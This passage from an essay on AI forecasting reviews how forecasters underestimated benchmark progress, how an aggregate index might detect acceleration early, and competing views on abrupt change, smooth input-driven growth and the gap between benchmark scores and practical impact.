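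Over the whole period, forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the record is less conclusive than the number of misses suggests. People write forecasting questions about tests that are new, hard and prominent, and companies work to raise their scores on those same tests. Many of the misses also come from a few bursts of progress, in 2022 and since 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would produce more forecast scores, but the scores would not necessarily be independent of one another.

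### Spotting a change early

Forecasters who cannot predict a break in a trend may still notice one quickly. An index that combines many tests helps because new results arrive often. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within three months. The same change would have taken years to establish on Hub5'00-SWB, where a year or more could pass between records.

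The simulations were easier than reality in that progress sped up on a single date, whereas Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be gradual and need other methods. Faults in the tests also affect the index, so companies that optimise for benchmarks could set off a false alarm. In the index's first real case, Epoch AI's first analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024 but used data up to December 2025, too late to be an early warning.

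A curve can fit past data well and still miss a change in the trend. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best overall predictions in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, but nobody could have drawn the second line before several reasoning models existed. Ho and colleagues' own forecast for October 2028 extends a single line, which gives an improvement about twice as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They call it naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

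### What do the 2010s imply?

One reading is that forecasters should expect more abrupt changes. Its most prominent supporters, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is already speeding up AI research. They rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. All of them now expect that during 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029.

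The best reply to the group's argument comes partly from its own record, since progress stayed behind the *AI 2027* forecast throughout its first year. The 2010s also support the argument less than they seem to. Deep networks changed the pace of progress in speech recognition, but they produced little sudden jump in accuracy and took six years to cut errors by two-thirds. However, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would be a new mechanism, so neither the 2010s nor a count of past jumps in technologies such as pyramids and steamships can rule it out.

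Todd takes a different view, that progress is fairly smooth as long as its inputs keep growing. In March 2025 he argued that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly credits the best AI forecasters with taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Grace's figures also fit this view, since large robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of all progress in the trends she studied.

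The speech researchers of 2009, however, could have projected their inputs perfectly and still been wrong by a factor of nearly three, because the method changed. Todd was right about the inputs but still predicted slower progress than occurred. The input-based view works best between changes of method, and its supporters have no special way of knowing when the next change will come.

A third group expects benchmark scores to rise faster than AI's practical effect. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 settled questions from a set commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in supercomputers and research papers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models get more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".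 Speech recognition had the same gap, as people kept typing after dictation became faster.

Revenue is the strongest evidence on the other side. The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Unusually, revenue exceeded the forecasts by more than benchmark scores did. Prieto also doubted some of his own evidence, because the supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations and most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. Still, revenue measures what customers will pay, not how much more they produce. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.
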